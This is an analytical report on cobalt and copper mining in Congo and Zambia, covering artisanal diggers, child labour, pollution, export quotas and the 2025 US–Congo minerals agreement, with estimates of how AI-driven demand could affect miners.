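A certificate modelled on the diamond scheme would do little for cobalt miners in southern Congo, because no rebel army funds itself from cobalt. Most cobalt goes into batteries, and its price nearly tripled between 2016 and early 2018 as investors bet on electric cars, then collapsed. This boom and bust makes cobalt a useful test of how a surge in demand affects people who dig a metal by hand.

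### Large mines and hand diggers

Congo mined 73 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication. The Chinese company CMOC produced 117,500 tonnes, about three-fifths of the Congolese total, from two mines, Kisanfu and Tenke Fungurume. The Swiss company Glencore produced 33,500 tonnes. The report lists 19,000 tonnes for a third company, Eurasian Resources Group (ERG), but ERG says it cut output to 5,700 tonnes that year (*ERG expects limited Congo cobalt hydroxide output recovery after deliberate 2025 cut*). By ownership stake, the top five producers in 2024 also included the Chinese battery maker CATL and Congo's state mining company, Gécamines (IISD, 2026).

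Artisanal miners' share of output rises and falls with the price. In 2019 it was 20 to 30 per cent of Congo's cobalt, by the estimate in Delve's *State of the Artisanal and Small-Scale Mining Sector 2020* (2020). By the end of 2024, when the price was close to a record low, it had shrunk to less than 2 per cent. (The Cobalt Institute gives 1.3 per cent of Congo's supply and 1.8 per cent of the world's. It has almost certainly swapped the two, since Congo's diggers can hardly supply a larger share of the world's cobalt than of their own country's.)

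Artisanal mining involves many more people than that share suggests. Delve estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 people mined cobalt artisanally in 2019. Recent counts still find more than 100,000 artisanal miners of copper and cobalt, partly because diggers switch to copper when cobalt is cheap. In the main household survey of the region, 90 per cent of miners worked by hand and 10 per cent worked for an industrial company.

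Artisanal and industrial mining are hard to separate. In the same survey, 16 per cent of the artisanal miners dug on land belonging to industrial mines. Kinch (2020) reports that hand-dug ore goes to buying depots and small processing plants, many of them run by Chinese nationals, and that since 2016 most of it has been blended and turned into cobalt hydroxide, a powder, before it leaves Congo. A researcher interviewed in Land and Climate Review's *Is artisanal mining really worse than industrial mining?* warns that officials often look for an excuse to replace diggers with big companies, so it matters who is blamed for each harm.

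Armed men sometimes take part in illegal mining too. Eurasian Resources Group (ERG) says men in uniform and groups of miners have occupied part of its Metalkol site near Kolwezi since August 2026 (Miningmx, *Illegal miners return to Eurasian Resources' Congo cobalt site*, 2026).

In October 2026 the depots and small plants in Kolwezi stopped buying while officials checked whether they were operating legally. Thousands of diggers protested, and in two days of clashes with the security forces one digger died, four were injured and police arrested 32, according to civil society groups quoted in allAfrica's *Accalmie à Kolwezi après des affrontements entre mineurs artisanaux* (2026). A sudden loss of buyers can evidently cause violence in the south as well as in the east.

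### Counting the children

The best evidence on child labour comes from Faber, Krause and Sánchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Artisanal Mining, Livelihoods, and Child Labor in the Cobalt Supply Chain*. They used satellite images and local scouts to find 180 mining sites and 426 communities within five kilometres of a site. Around the end of 2016, their surveyors visited a random 150 of these communities and questioned 2,635 households. They also interviewed 1,575 children without their parents present. Apple, BMW, Samsung SDI and Sony helped pay for the survey, though the researchers kept ownership of the data and say no sponsor tried to influence them.

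Eleven per cent of the children aged 3 to 17 worked outside the home, and about a quarter of those worked in mining. That comes to an estimated 4,714 children, or 13 per cent of the miners living in these communities. About half of these children were 15 to 17 years old, and 8 per cent were younger than ten. Most sorted or washed ore or worked on the surface, though some dug underground.

The estimate of 4,714 children is far below the 40,000 that campaigners often quote from UNICEF. Estimates as high as UNICEF's tend to cover all artisanal mining in the former province of Katanga, while Faber and colleagues counted only children living near a copper or cobalt mine, at the start of the rainy season, when many families farm. Their figures imply a total of about 36,000 miners, far fewer than Delve's estimate of 150,000 to 200,000. If 13 per cent of Delve's total were children, there would be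 roughly 20,000 to 26,000 of them. So 4,714 is probably too low for the whole region, and parents may also have under-reported their children's work.

The survey is less informative about causes. Families with a child in mining had incomes 40 per cent lower than other families and lived closer to a mine, at an average distance of 4 kilometres rather than 6.5. Poverty may push children into the pits, or a nearby mine may make it easy to send them, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether higher demand would reduce child labour, since a better price raises parents' earnings but also what a child can earn.

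Malpede (2025), in *The Dark Side of Batteries*, comes closer to an answer by comparing villages near cobalt deposits with other villages, before and after demand for lithium-ion batteries rose sharply around 2007. Geology determines where the deposits are, so the comparison doesn't depend on where miners chose to dig. Children near cobalt got less schooling, and *Children living in cobalt-rich areas in the DRC show poor educational outcomes* puts the difference at about a quarter of a year. They also developed more slowly, physically and mentally. An earlier version, Malpede (2022), found that they were more likely to work outside the home.

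This is the strongest sign that demand for cobalt has hurt children, but it doesn't isolate the effect of artisanal mining, because large mines were expanding around the same deposits at the same time. Malpede attributes part of the damage to pollution.

### Metals in the body

Toxicologists tested people living in and near a Kolwezi neighbourhood that diggers had turned into a cobalt mine. Those in the neighbourhood had much more cobalt in their blood and urine than those nearby. The difference was greatest among children, who also showed signs of DNA damage related to exposure.

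Both groups lived in the same town, so they breathed much the same background pollution from the big mines. The difference between them is therefore good evidence that digging among the houses raised people's exposure. It is weaker evidence of illness, because although DNA damage of this kind can precede disease, the study covered only one neighbourhood and did not follow people to see who fell ill.

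The evidence on birth defects is more uncertain. *Late modern war and the geos* summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found visible birth defects were associated with a father's work in mining. The summary calls metal exposure "a causal factor", but the passage it quotes from the study reports only "associations". Miners' families may differ from others in diet, income or how close they live to a smelter, and any of these could affect a pregnancy.

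In Lubumbashi, the other big mining city of the south, doctors recorded 72 malformations in 12,320 live births, or 5.8 per thousand, according to *Congenital malformations in Lubumbashi (Democratic Republic of Congo)*. They suspected that the metals found in local people's urine were a cause. But they counted only defects visible at birth, in 11 of the city's 80 maternity units, and didn't compare mining families with other families, so it's impossible to tell from this figure whether mining contributed.

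Campaigners such as RAID trace much of the water pollution to industrial mines. High concentrations of metal downstream of a mine show that the water is unsafe, but not always who polluted it, since diggers wash ore in the same rivers and older mines left waste behind. Gittard and Hu (2026) address much of this problem by comparing children's health in villages upstream and downstream of 2,016 industrial mines across Africa, before and after each mine opened. However, an average for the continent cannot identify which company near Kolwezi polluted a particular river.

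### Collapses, wages and evictions

In 2019, a collapse killed 43 artisanal miners at an industrial site majority-owned by a Glencore subsidiary. *Why the cobalt market needs Congo's "illegal" miners* reports that the government sent the army to clear around 20,000 diggers from the area. The 43 deaths amount to about two per thousand diggers. Dozens more people died at another site, the Mulondo mine, in 2025. A local news site has since reported a deal to let miners back into part of that mine, but The Rio Times' *Congo Deal Would Reopen Deadly Mine Site* (2026) describes the deal as unconfirmed.

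News reports cover disasters like these but often miss a fall that kills one man in a tunnel. Without a full count of deaths and a reliable count of diggers, nobody can calculate a yearly death rate or tell whether it is rising.

Jobs in the industrial mines are safer from this kind of collapse, but workers there also have complaints. In July 2026, employees of Kamoa Copper marched in Kolwezi for better conditions and faster talks on their collective agreement, according to Radio Okapi's *Des agents de Kamoa Copper manifestent à Kolwezi* (2026). The march is evidence of discontent, but not of how their pay compares with other work. Families in the 2016 survey had an average income of only $22 per person a month.

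An agreement signed on 23 October 2026 provides for moving more than 20,000 diggers from the Kamilombe mine near Kolwezi to a zone about 60 kilometres from the city centre, according to Radio Okapi's *Lualaba : début processus de délocalisation et d'indemnisation* (2026). Only the roughly 6,000 who own pits receive compensation, according to allAfrica's *À Kolwezi, l'indemnisation des mineurs artisanaux déguerpis de Kamilombe jugée «dérisoire»* (2026). They get $1,200 for a copper pit or $400 for a cobalt pit.

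One owner said he had spent about $8,000 and eight months digging a pit that had not yet produced anything. A local campaigner says the law requires compensation at the property's value plus 50 per cent. If the pit was worth the $8,000 he spent, by that rule he should have received $12,000, at least ten times what he was offered. A new site 60 kilometres away is a poor substitute for people whose homes and children's schools are in Kolwezi, even if the government does want to regulate artisanal mining better, as it says.

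### The price boom as a test

At the start of 2017 cobalt sold for about $15 a pound. CRU's *Artisanal mining will balance the cobalt market* attributes the rise that followed to shortages, stockpiling by investors and growing demand for batteries. The price then fell about 70 per cent from its peak after mines produced too much.

| | Before the boom | Boom | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per pound | About $15 | Up to $44 in 2018 | About $13 in June 2020 |
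| Traders' revenue per pound | $7 in 2016 | $18 in 2017 | No estimate |
| Artisanal output, tonnes | 6,500 in 2016 | Over 19,000 in 2017 | 15,000 to 30,000 in 2019 |

Artisanal output nearly tripled in a year while traders' revenue per pound rose by about 150 per cent, so the supply elasticity was a little above one. The earlier examples for mining as a whole used a short-run elasticity of 0.2. CRU estimated the output and revenue figures from incomplete data, but even a large error would leave the elasticity well above 0.2.

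It is less clear what happened when cobalt prices fell. Mining Weekly's *Congo's swing producers turn to copper after cobalt meltdown* reports that one cooperative in Lualaba went from 4,000 tonnes of cobalt ore a month to about 300, and halved its workforce to around 500. A specialist quoted in the article expected artisanal cobalt production to fall by more than 70 per cent in 2019, but the later estimates in the table don't show a fall of that size. The forecast may have been wrong, diggers with no other work may have kept mining for less money, or the estimates may be poor.

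Diggers presumably earned more during the boom, since so many joined in, but there is no good measurement of how much more. CRU reports that in early 2018 they received about $7,000 a tonne for material containing 15 per cent cobalt, and calls this around 10 per cent of the market price. But the market price it uses, about $69,000, is for a tonne of pure cobalt. The cobalt in a tonne of the diggers' material was worth only $10,350, so $7,000 would be 68 per cent of its value. That is more than traders themselves were getting, so CRU may have meant $7,000 per tonne of cobalt contained, in which case its 10 per cent is right.

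Faber and colleagues' survey is a better guide. Miners received less than half of what traders farther down the chain were paid for the same grade, and possibly as little as 6 per cent. In most places they worked in small teams with no larger organisation to bargain for them. They also had little protection against a fall in price, because the average family's liquid assets were worth only about two months' income.

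That survey took place just before the steepest part of the boom and would have been a good baseline for a second one in 2018. No second survey was done, so the effect of the boom on schooling remains unknown. Malpede's result comes from the earlier rise in battery demand, and applying it to a two-year price spike would be a guess. There is no yearly data on accidents either. The disaster that killed 43 miners happened in 2019, well after the price had peaked, which suggests that mining remains dangerous when the price falls. Diggers who earn less per sack may even take more risks.

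### Supervised mining at Mutoshi

Formalisation means giving artisanal miners legal sites, safety rules and recognised buyers. The best-known trial began in January 2018 at Mutoshi, a site in Kolwezi belonging to the mining company Chemaf. The commodity trader Trafigura, the miners' cooperative COMIAKOL and the non-profit Pact ran it with Chemaf and government agencies, according to the Geneva Center for Business and Human Rights. They fenced the site, controlled entry and used machines for some of the work, and Trafigura bought the ore.

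*The Mutoshi Pilot Project* (Johansson de Silva, Strauss and Morisho, 2019), a formal evaluation of the project, combined a survey of miners with interviews to estimate effects on households and the local economy. Trafigura, which bought the ore, commissioned the evaluation, so it was not independent. Diggers who accept registration and rules may also differ from those who don't, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two groups the site caused.

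Mutoshi shrank and then closed for reasons that had little to do with safety. When the cobalt price fell in 2019, the site lost about 2,800 of its 4,100 authorised diggers. It closed in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never reopened. Trafigura ended the project that December because Chemaf wanted to build an industrial mine there and a new law required all artisanal cobalt to go through a state company (Engineering News, *Trafigura's Congo artisanal cobalt project to end, replaced by industrial mining*).

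Diggers are now being moved off Mutoshi as well. About 10,000 were working there in November 2026, when a civil society group told them to leave by the end of the month so that Chemaf, now under the American company Virtus Minerals, could start its processing plant. According to *Kolwezi : fin annoncée de l'exploitation artisanale à Mutoshi* (Mapenziyake, 2026), each registered digger is to receive $150 over three months, a 25-kilo sack of maize flour, free health care and a place at another Chemaf site until the government finishes preparing a permanent one. Unlike the payments at Kamilombe, this offer is not limited to pit owners. Whether diggers end up better or worse off depends mainly on how much ore they find at the new site.

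Cobalt for Development, a pilot project backed by car and electronics companies, similarly concluded from its own experience that mining law and a lack of political will hinder the formalisation of artisanal cobalt mining more than technical problems do. This is a self-assessment, but it fits what happened at Mutoshi.

### The state buyer and the child-labour programmes

In 2019 Congo gave a state company, Entreprise Générale du Cobalt (EGC), the exclusive right to buy artisanal cobalt. A single buyer could pay a fair price and refuse ore from unsafe pits, but it could also underpay diggers, who aren't allowed to sell to anyone else. EGC took years to start operating. It has now presented its first 1,000 tonnes of traceable cobalt, without disclosing how it would sell them, according to *Congo produces first 1,000t of traceable artisanal cobalt*.

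Congo's export limits allow EGC to export 470 tonnes a month, or 5,640 tonnes a year. That would have covered all artisanal output in 2024 but less than a third of it in 2017. In another boom, diggers would probably sell the rest illegally. EGC has announced what it bought, but so far no one has evaluated whether its suppliers earn more or work more safely.

Programmes to get children out of the mines have mostly published their own success stories. The African Development Bank's *From Mine Shafts to Classrooms* (2025) describes a 13-year-old girl who used to scavenge for cobalt and now attends school in Kolwezi, and says the programme has transformed thousands of lives. The article is sponsored content and doesn't compare children in the programme with similar children outside it, some of whom may also have gone back to school.

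Children get round bans at the mine gate by moving to another site, working at different hours or paying someone to let them in, according to Mining Focus Africa's *Families in the DRC increasingly rely on children working in cobalt mines*. The children earn up to $2.50 a day, which usually goes to their mothers for food or school fees. Faber and colleagues therefore suggested paying families who keep their children away from the mines and testing this on a small scale before spending more.

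### Refusing to buy, and going to court

Some companies that avoid artisanal cobalt have looked for the metal outside Congo, according to the campaign group Earthworks. Nobody has shown that refusing to buy protects children, although it does protect a company's brand. Faber and colleagues warn that lower demand could increase child labour by making families poorer. The boycott of tin and tantalum from eastern Congo after 2010 is a discouraging precedent. Artisanal cobalt is also hard to avoid when processing plants blend ore from many sources.

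In 2019, families of children killed or injured in Congolese cobalt mines sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. They sued under a US law that lets victims of forced labour claim damages from anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that uses it. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2024. The judges held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain does not amount to taking part in a venture with the people who mine it, so they did not have to test the families' evidence about the mines.

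After the ruling, technology companies that only buy cobalt face little legal risk under this law. The risk might be greater if they invested directly in mining companies, as some are now discussing, because an investor looks more like a participant than a distant customer does.

### How much AI could add

Electric vehicles and portable electronics, such as phones and laptops, account for most cobalt demand. According to the Cobalt Institute, electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes in 2025 and portable electronics 93,000, out of a total of 276,000. S&P Global quotes a Chinese research firm that ranks electronics slightly ahead of vehicles.

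Data centres could add only a little to cobalt demand, even on a high estimate. Suppose they install the 25 gigawatts of four-hour batteries from the earlier example over five years, all of a cobalt-rich design that uses 0.2 kilos per kilowatt-hour. That would take 20,000 tonnes of cobalt, or 4,000 a year, about 1.4 per cent of current demand. If the elasticities of supply and demand are each 0.2, the cobalt price would rise by about 4 per cent. The actual rise would probably be well under half of that, because many of these batteries will contain no cobalt.

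AI is more likely to affect Kolwezi through copper. In the earlier example, AI adds 2 per cent to world copper demand and raises the price by 5 per cent. If the number of diggers rose in proportion to the price, as artisanal cobalt output roughly did in 2017, another 7,500 to 10,000 people would start digging. About 1,000 to 1,300 of them would be under 18 if the share of children stayed at 13 per cent. These numbers are very rough, and some of the new diggers would be better off than before.

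The clearance of Kamilombe alone displaced more than 20,000 diggers, so decisions about who may use the land probably matter more to artisanal miners than a 5 per cent change in the copper price. But a higher price also gives companies more reason to want that land.

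## Congo's cobalt export quotas and its agreement with the United States

If the world needs more of a metal, the governments that control the ore should be able to demand better terms. Since 2025, Congo has tried to do this by restricting cobalt exports to raise the price, and by giving American companies first access to some of its mines in the hope of getting investment and help against M23. The government could gain from both without much of the money reaching people who live near the mines.

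### The export limits

Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, when the price was at a nine-year low. After it extended the suspension in June, producers including Glencore and CMOC declared force majeure, saying that events outside their control had stopped them from fulfilling contracts, according to *Congo to replace cobalt export ban with quotas from Oct 16*. In October 2025 Congo replaced the suspension with quotas on how much cobalt each company may export.

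The regulator, ARECOMS, allowed cobalt exports of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. The yearly limit is less than half of the about 204,000 tonnes that Congo produced in 2024, according to Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026). Producers share 87,000 tonnes of the yearly limit, and ARECOMS controls the other 9,600.

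*Congo's cobalt producers still waiting for export approvals* reports that the 2026 quota is 31,920 tonnes for CMOC and 18,840 tonnes for Glencore. CMOC's quota is 27 per cent of its 2025 production, while Glencore's is 56 per cent. This difference probably helps to explain why Glencore supports the quotas and CMOC opposes them.

The system started slowly, and ARECOMS let companies use their 2025 quotas until the end of March 2026. ARECOMS was stricter with quotas for the first half of 2026. It took back any amount that companies hadn't used by 30 June and added it to its own share, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026).

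### Selling less at a higher price

The restrictions raised the price at first. The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, more than quadrupled and peaked in April 2026, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). By late November it had fallen by almost half. allAfrica's *Afrique Centrale* (2026) gives export prices of about $58,000 a tonne in early 2026 and $33,500 in November. It reports this as a 30 per cent fall, but the fall between those two prices is 42 per cent.

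Congo exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, about 42 per cent of the more than 145,000 tonnes it exported in the same months of 2024. To earn the same amount, it needed a price about 2.4 times as high.

| Price compared with before the ban | Revenue from cobalt sales compared with before |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% |
| 2.4 times as high | 100% |
| 4 times as high, roughly the April 2026 peak | 170% |
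| Twice as high, roughly November 2026 | 85% |

These figures make the quotas look slightly better than they were, because they start from the bottom of the market in early 2025, when the price was below its 2024 average. Congo also went eight months in 2025 with no legal cobalt exports. Even at the April peak, the extra revenue would have taken nearly a year to make up for those months. But companies still have much of the cobalt they couldn't export, and Congo can tax it when they sell it.

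A royalty set as a percentage of sales would rise and fall with this revenue. In April, President Tshisekedi's office expected large tax receipts from cobalt in 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026). The market was at its peak then, so the expectation now looks optimistic.

### Why the price fell again

The quotas limit exports, but companies have kept mining because the ore also contains copper. CMOC produced 61,073 tonnes of cobalt in the first half of 2025, according to the news site Businessfront, although Congo banned cobalt exports for most of that period. If CMOC keeps producing at its 2025 rate and exports only its quota, it will add about 85,000 tonnes to its stocks each year, almost a third of world demand. Buyers know that this cobalt may eventually reach the market, so they have less reason to pay a high price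 now. Since the mines keep running, the quotas also do little to reduce pollution around them.

Congo stopped all cobalt exports again on 30 November 2026. ARECOMS blamed the fall in price on weaker consumption, rising stocks and speculation. It will review the ban after four months, but exports will resume only when it issues a new decision. Companies lose any quotas they had not used when the ban began, and the ban also applies to cargoes that already had permission to leave, according to allAfrica.

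A dominant producer can raise the price more easily in the short run than over a decade. Write *c* for Congo's share of world supply, and *E* and *D* for the supply and demand elasticities, as before. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by *D* per cent and other producers sell *E* per cent more. Congo's own sales then fall by this percentage:

(*D* + (1 − *c*) × *E*) ÷ *c*

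If Congo has 75 per cent of the market and both elasticities are 0.2, the result is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. The inverse is about 3, so a 10 per cent cut in Congo's exports raises the price by about 30 per cent. The table compares this with other cases, using the same illustrative elasticities as the earlier price examples.

| Producer that exports 10% less | Supply and demand elasticities | Price rise | Change in its revenue |
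|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of world supply, first year or two | 0.2 and 0.2 | 30% | +17% |
| 75% of world supply, after a decade | 1.0 and 0.6 | 9% | −2% |
| 15% of world supply, first year or two | 0.2 and 0.2 | 4% | −6% |

The last row roughly describes Congo's position in copper. AI may add much more to copper demand than to cobalt demand, but Congo could not profitably restrict copper exports on its own. Its power over cobalt comes mainly from its large market share, and AI adds little to it.

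In its 2026 outlook, the IEA raised its projection of the cobalt shortage in 2035 from just over 15 per cent to over 25 per cent, because it expects the quotas to reduce Congolese production. A shortage that large would raise the price of cobalt and lead more carmakers to choose batteries without it, which would narrow the gap.

Many carmakers already use cobalt-free batteries, and the IEA has lowered its forecast of cobalt demand to 2040 as a result. A carmaker planning a model for 2030 may worry more about another sudden export ban than about today's price. If it designs the car around a cobalt-free battery, Congo probably loses that business for as long as the model stays in production.

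### Diggers and smugglers

Artisanal miners have gained less than the rise in the world price would suggest, if they have gained at all. The export restrictions also apply to their cobalt, and they can't benefit from a high price abroad if local buyers have no right to export. *Congo to revoke cobalt quotas for companies that fail to export* reports that ARECOMS can also revoke the quotas of companies that process artisanal cobalt, except the state-backed buyer. This gives private companies a strong reason to refuse artisanal cobalt, which leaves miners with fewer buyers.

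In December 2025 the government also suspended artisanal processing centres, citing illegal trade and poor labour and environmental standards. Public Citizen's *Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty* (2026), a memo by four American campaign and church groups, warns that the suspension could cause unrest among people who depend on artisanal mining. Some diggers can switch to copper, which would reduce their losses. The main household survey of the region dates from around the end of 2016, so it can't show how the quotas have affected diggers' incomes.

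The quotas also create a reason to smuggle, because cobalt that can't leave legally is worth less inside Congo than outside. But cobalt is hard to hide, because a million dollars' worth at November's price weighs about 30 tonnes, twice as much as the same value of coltan. Large-scale smugglers would need trucks and probably the help of border officials.

### Indonesia's nickel ban

Indonesia used export controls to build a domestic nickel-processing industry. It banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020. Chinese companies that needed the ore built smelters there, and the IEA ranks Indonesia as the world's largest nickel refiner. The industry employs tens of thousands of people, but many smelters run on coal, and an explosion at one on the island of Sulawesi killed 21 workers in December 2023.

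Congo's quotas limit how much cobalt it sells, whereas Indonesia's ban led to much higher nickel production. Some of Indonesia's nickel ore also contains cobalt, which makes the country the second-largest cobalt producer. It therefore gains customers whenever Congo stops exporting.

Congo came closer to Indonesia's policy in June 2026, when it banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026). Concentrate is crushed ore with much of the waste rock removed. The government wants companies to process it in Congo. To repeat Indonesia's success, Congo would need far more electricity than it has. If that power came from coal, Congo could also repeat much of Indonesia's pollution.

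### What Congo and the United States promised

Congo and the United States signed their partnership in Washington on 4 December 2025, as part of a package called the Washington Accords. The package built on the peace agreement Congo and Rwanda had signed in June. The United States offered economic ties to both sides of the conflict, because it also signed a separate framework with Rwanda covering mining, mineral processing, energy and trade, as Kinch reports.

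The main terms below come from an unsigned copy of the U.S. and DRC governments' *Strategic Partnership Agreement*.

| Subject | Congo | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New mining projects | Must let American companies make the first offers | Must consider whether it can support them |
| Tax | Must change its law to offer ten years of stable, renewable tax terms and faster refunds | No matching duty |
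| Cobalt | Must notify Washington of changes to quotas or bans | No matching duty |
| Lobito railway | Aims to use it for half the copper and 30% of the cobalt that the state sells from certain ventures | Intends to encourage financing |
| Security | Agrees to explore a memorandum | Agrees to explore a memorandum |
| Public money | No duty to spend any | No duty to spend any |

The right to make the first offer applies to projects that Congo places on a list called the Strategic Asset Reserve. Suppose Congo announces a lithium project on 1 January. American companies have until the end of March to make proposals. Each company that does gets three months to negotiate and can extend this once, so talks may last until the end of September. Congo then invites offers from other countries' companies, except those that are Chinese or at least a third Chinese-owned. If nobody has won the project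 after a year, a joint committee discusses what to do and may extend the process.

Congo can reject any offer, but a seller usually gets a better price when more buyers compete. If an American company offers $300 million and a Chinese company would have paid $400 million, Congo can't simply take the higher offer. It can wait, but that delays the mine and any tax the mine would pay.

The agreement doesn't transfer mines that Chinese companies already own. It offers tax benefits to other projects, with limits on Chinese ownership that fall from 40 per cent now to 10 per cent after 20 years. A project can qualify if Americans hold a majority, or if companies from the United States and other permitted countries together own at least 40 per cent and control it. Public Citizen overstates the rule when it says that Americans must hold a majority.

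### Rubaya and the other mines on offer

An early version of Congo's list of assets for US investors included manganese, lithium and gold permits, state-owned coltan and tungsten assets, and the Mutoshi copper and cobalt project, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Congo offers manganese, copper-cobalt and lithium assets to US investors* (2026). A month later, Congo added the coltan mines at Rubaya, which M23 controls. *Congo offers tantalum deposit under M23 control to US in minerals pact* (Adihe Kasongo and Adombila, 2026) cites a government document that estimates it would cost $50 million to $150 million to restart and expand commercial production there, and describes Rubaya as a potential source of "fully traceable, conflict-free" tantalum.

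Congo can't deliver that while M23 holds the mines. An M23 official said the government was trying to draw the United States into retaking the area by force, and that a private party, not the state, owns the mining rights. M23 has an interest in discouraging investors, but a dispute over ownership would deter them whoever controlled the town.

A US State Department official said that American companies were interested in Rubaya, but that any investment would have to move in parallel with the peace process, according to Zawya's *US companies eye Congo mining assets including Rubaya, State Dept official says*. The agreement does not set this condition for the mines in general, so American companies can bid for copper in the south whether or not M23 withdraws in the east.

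The offer gives Washington a commercial reason to press Rwanda and M23 to leave. It could also make M23 less willing to give up the mines, since it now knows American companies want them. Even after a peaceful handover, many of Rubaya's diggers could lose their work if an industrial mine replaced them.

### The first year

In a press release marking the anniversary, *U.S. and DR Congo Commemorate One Year of Washington Accords* (2026), Congo's government described commitments as met and investment as rising. A joint statement by the two governments in November gave no figure for money spent or jobs created in Congo, according to allAfrica, which lists what each side had done.

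| Project | Progress by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copper for the United States | 12,000 tonnes delivered to an American stockpile as a trial |
| List of mining projects | Presented in February, a month late |
| New tax law | Signed into law in August, ahead of the deadline |
| Railway in Congo | Concession signed in August; first results of repair studies due in March 2027 |
| Port and railway in Angola | American loan of $553 million signed in December 2025 |
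| Inga 3 hydroelectric dam | Studies unfinished and construction money not yet raised |
| Joint economic forum | No public date, though the deadline for setting one was 4 December |

The copper, worth about $156 million at $13,000 a tonne, came through the Swiss trader Mercuria. Congo's state mining company, Gécamines, had said in January that it would buy 100,000 tonnes from CMOC's Tenke Fungurume mine in 2026 for the American market. The Congolese state has the right to buy some of the mine's output, so the United States can get copper from a Chinese-run mine without owning the mine.

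The Lobito railway runs from the mines of southern Congo through Angola to the Atlantic port of Lobito. Trains already use it, but poor track in Congo slows them. The Portuguese builder Mota-Engil now has the concession for the Congolese section. The American loan pays for work in Angola only, and the Biden administration announced it a year before the agreement, so the loan isn't good evidence of what the agreement achieved.

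If the railway repairs make transport cheaper, mines will keep more of what buyers pay for their copper. Chinese-owned mines could benefit too, because the agreement requires the railway to be open to all qualified operators. People living near the line may gain little unless it also carries their crops and other goods at prices they can afford.

American investors have also bought operating mines. Virtus Minerals' takeover of Chemaf was the first such purchase under the partnership. The State Department official called it "a real foundational project for the agreement".

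### Investment, security and scrutiny

The strongest argument for the agreement is that a second group of serious buyers could help Congo's government get better prices, since Chinese companies dominate the country's copper and cobalt. The United States has also put pressure on Rwanda, most recently by sanctioning its defence ministry in October. But it began imposing sanctions before the agreement, so Congo might have received some of this help anyway. The agreement does not oblige American forces to protect Congo, and M23 still holds Rubaya.

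Public Citizen objects that most of Congo's promises are binding, while many of the American ones are only intentions. The agreement's text largely supports this, although some of Congo's aims aren't binding either. The agreement also stays in force for five years after either side gives notice that it is leaving.

Ten years of stable tax terms could cost Congo revenue if AI and electrification raise metal prices. A fixed-percentage royalty would still bring in more money as prices rose, but Congo might be unable to add a new tax on unusually high profits at these mines. The State Department official said investors' main worry was that the tax rules might change, and without some assurance they might not build the mines at all.

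The government didn't submit the agreement to parliament for approval, according to Public Citizen, and a group of lawyers has challenged it in the constitutional court. Information that the two governments exchange is confidential unless the law requires them to disclose it. Confidentiality can keep the public from learning about a deal's terms for years, as happened with the secret amendment to the Sicomines deal. In August 2026, 54 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked for more transparency and for binding protections for workers, communities and the environment. Other members of Congress are trying to repeal the conflict-minerals disclosure rules, which would reduce scrutiny of the buyers.

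Tshisekedi has also used the agreement to justify changing the constitution. His coalition wants the change so that he can have a third term, and in May he presented it as something the agreement required. Neema (2026), in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, argues that this is a pretext. The agreement does mention "constitutional reforms", but only to bring Congo's laws into line with its terms, and Neema thinks changes to tax and mining law would be enough. He warns that a fight over a third term could cause serious violence in the copper and cobalt region, which the eastern war has largely spared. If that happened, the harm could easily outweigh the benefits of the agreement's investments.

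### Control of geological data

Congo could bargain better if it knew more about its own deposits. In September 2026 it announced plans to tighten state control over geological data and build a national databank, using new mapping, aerial surveys and digitised archives (Adombila, 2026, *Congo extends state control over mining*). For example, a company's surveys might show that a deposit is worth $1 billion, while the ministry, with only an old map, values it at $200 million. The ministry may then accept a price it would have rejected if it had seen the surveys.

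Good data can also attract investors by lowering the risk of drilling in the wrong place. But state control of the data helps the public only if all bidders can see the same information. An official who controls access could give a favoured company an advantage that is very hard to detect. The United States has offered to help evaluate Congo's existing mineral data, including records at the Royal Museum for Central Africa in Belgium, so Congo will also have to decide how much its American partners may see before they bid.

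### Who gained bargaining power

The Congolese state has gained some power over cobalt buyers, but it has to keep restricting exports to use that power, and each new ban encourages customers to look elsewhere. Its regulators have gained more power than the state as a whole. One of them, ARECOMS, decides when exports resume and controls a quota that would be worth about $320 million at November's price. Since April 2026 it has also run a strategic reserve through which the state can buy, hold and sell cobalt, coltan and germanium. These powers could help steady the market, but they also give companies a reason to bribe the officials who hold them.

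CMOC can no longer export most of its cobalt, and Chinese companies can no longer compete early for listed projects. But Chinese companies still own many of the best mines and can still sell copper. American companies have gained an option on future mines and have so far received a small amount of metal.

Mining communities have gained the least. The agreement includes promises to look into legal sites and fairer markets for artisanal miners, but it gives them no vote on projects and no fixed share of the revenue. At Mutoshi, diggers are already having to leave to make room for Virtus.

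## Copper mining and pollution in Zambia

Zambia shares the Copperbelt with southern Congo, but no armed group funds itself from Zambia's mines. Industrial companies produce most of the copper, so the main risk to people nearby is polluted water, soil and air. Data centres need large amounts of copper, and Zambia's government wants to nearly quadruple the country's output by 2031.

### How copper mining makes tailings

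The ore at Chambishi, a mining town in Zambia's Copperbelt province, often contains less than 1 per cent copper. In a study for Zambia's environmental regulator, *Environmental and Social Incident Impact Assessment Report for the Tailings Dam Failure*, Chilongo, Kampeshi and colleagues (2025) describe how Sino-Metals Leach Zambia processes it. The company grinds the ore to a fine powder, mixes it with water and chemicals, and blows air through it. Copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise, and workers skim them off. The mud left behind is called tailings.

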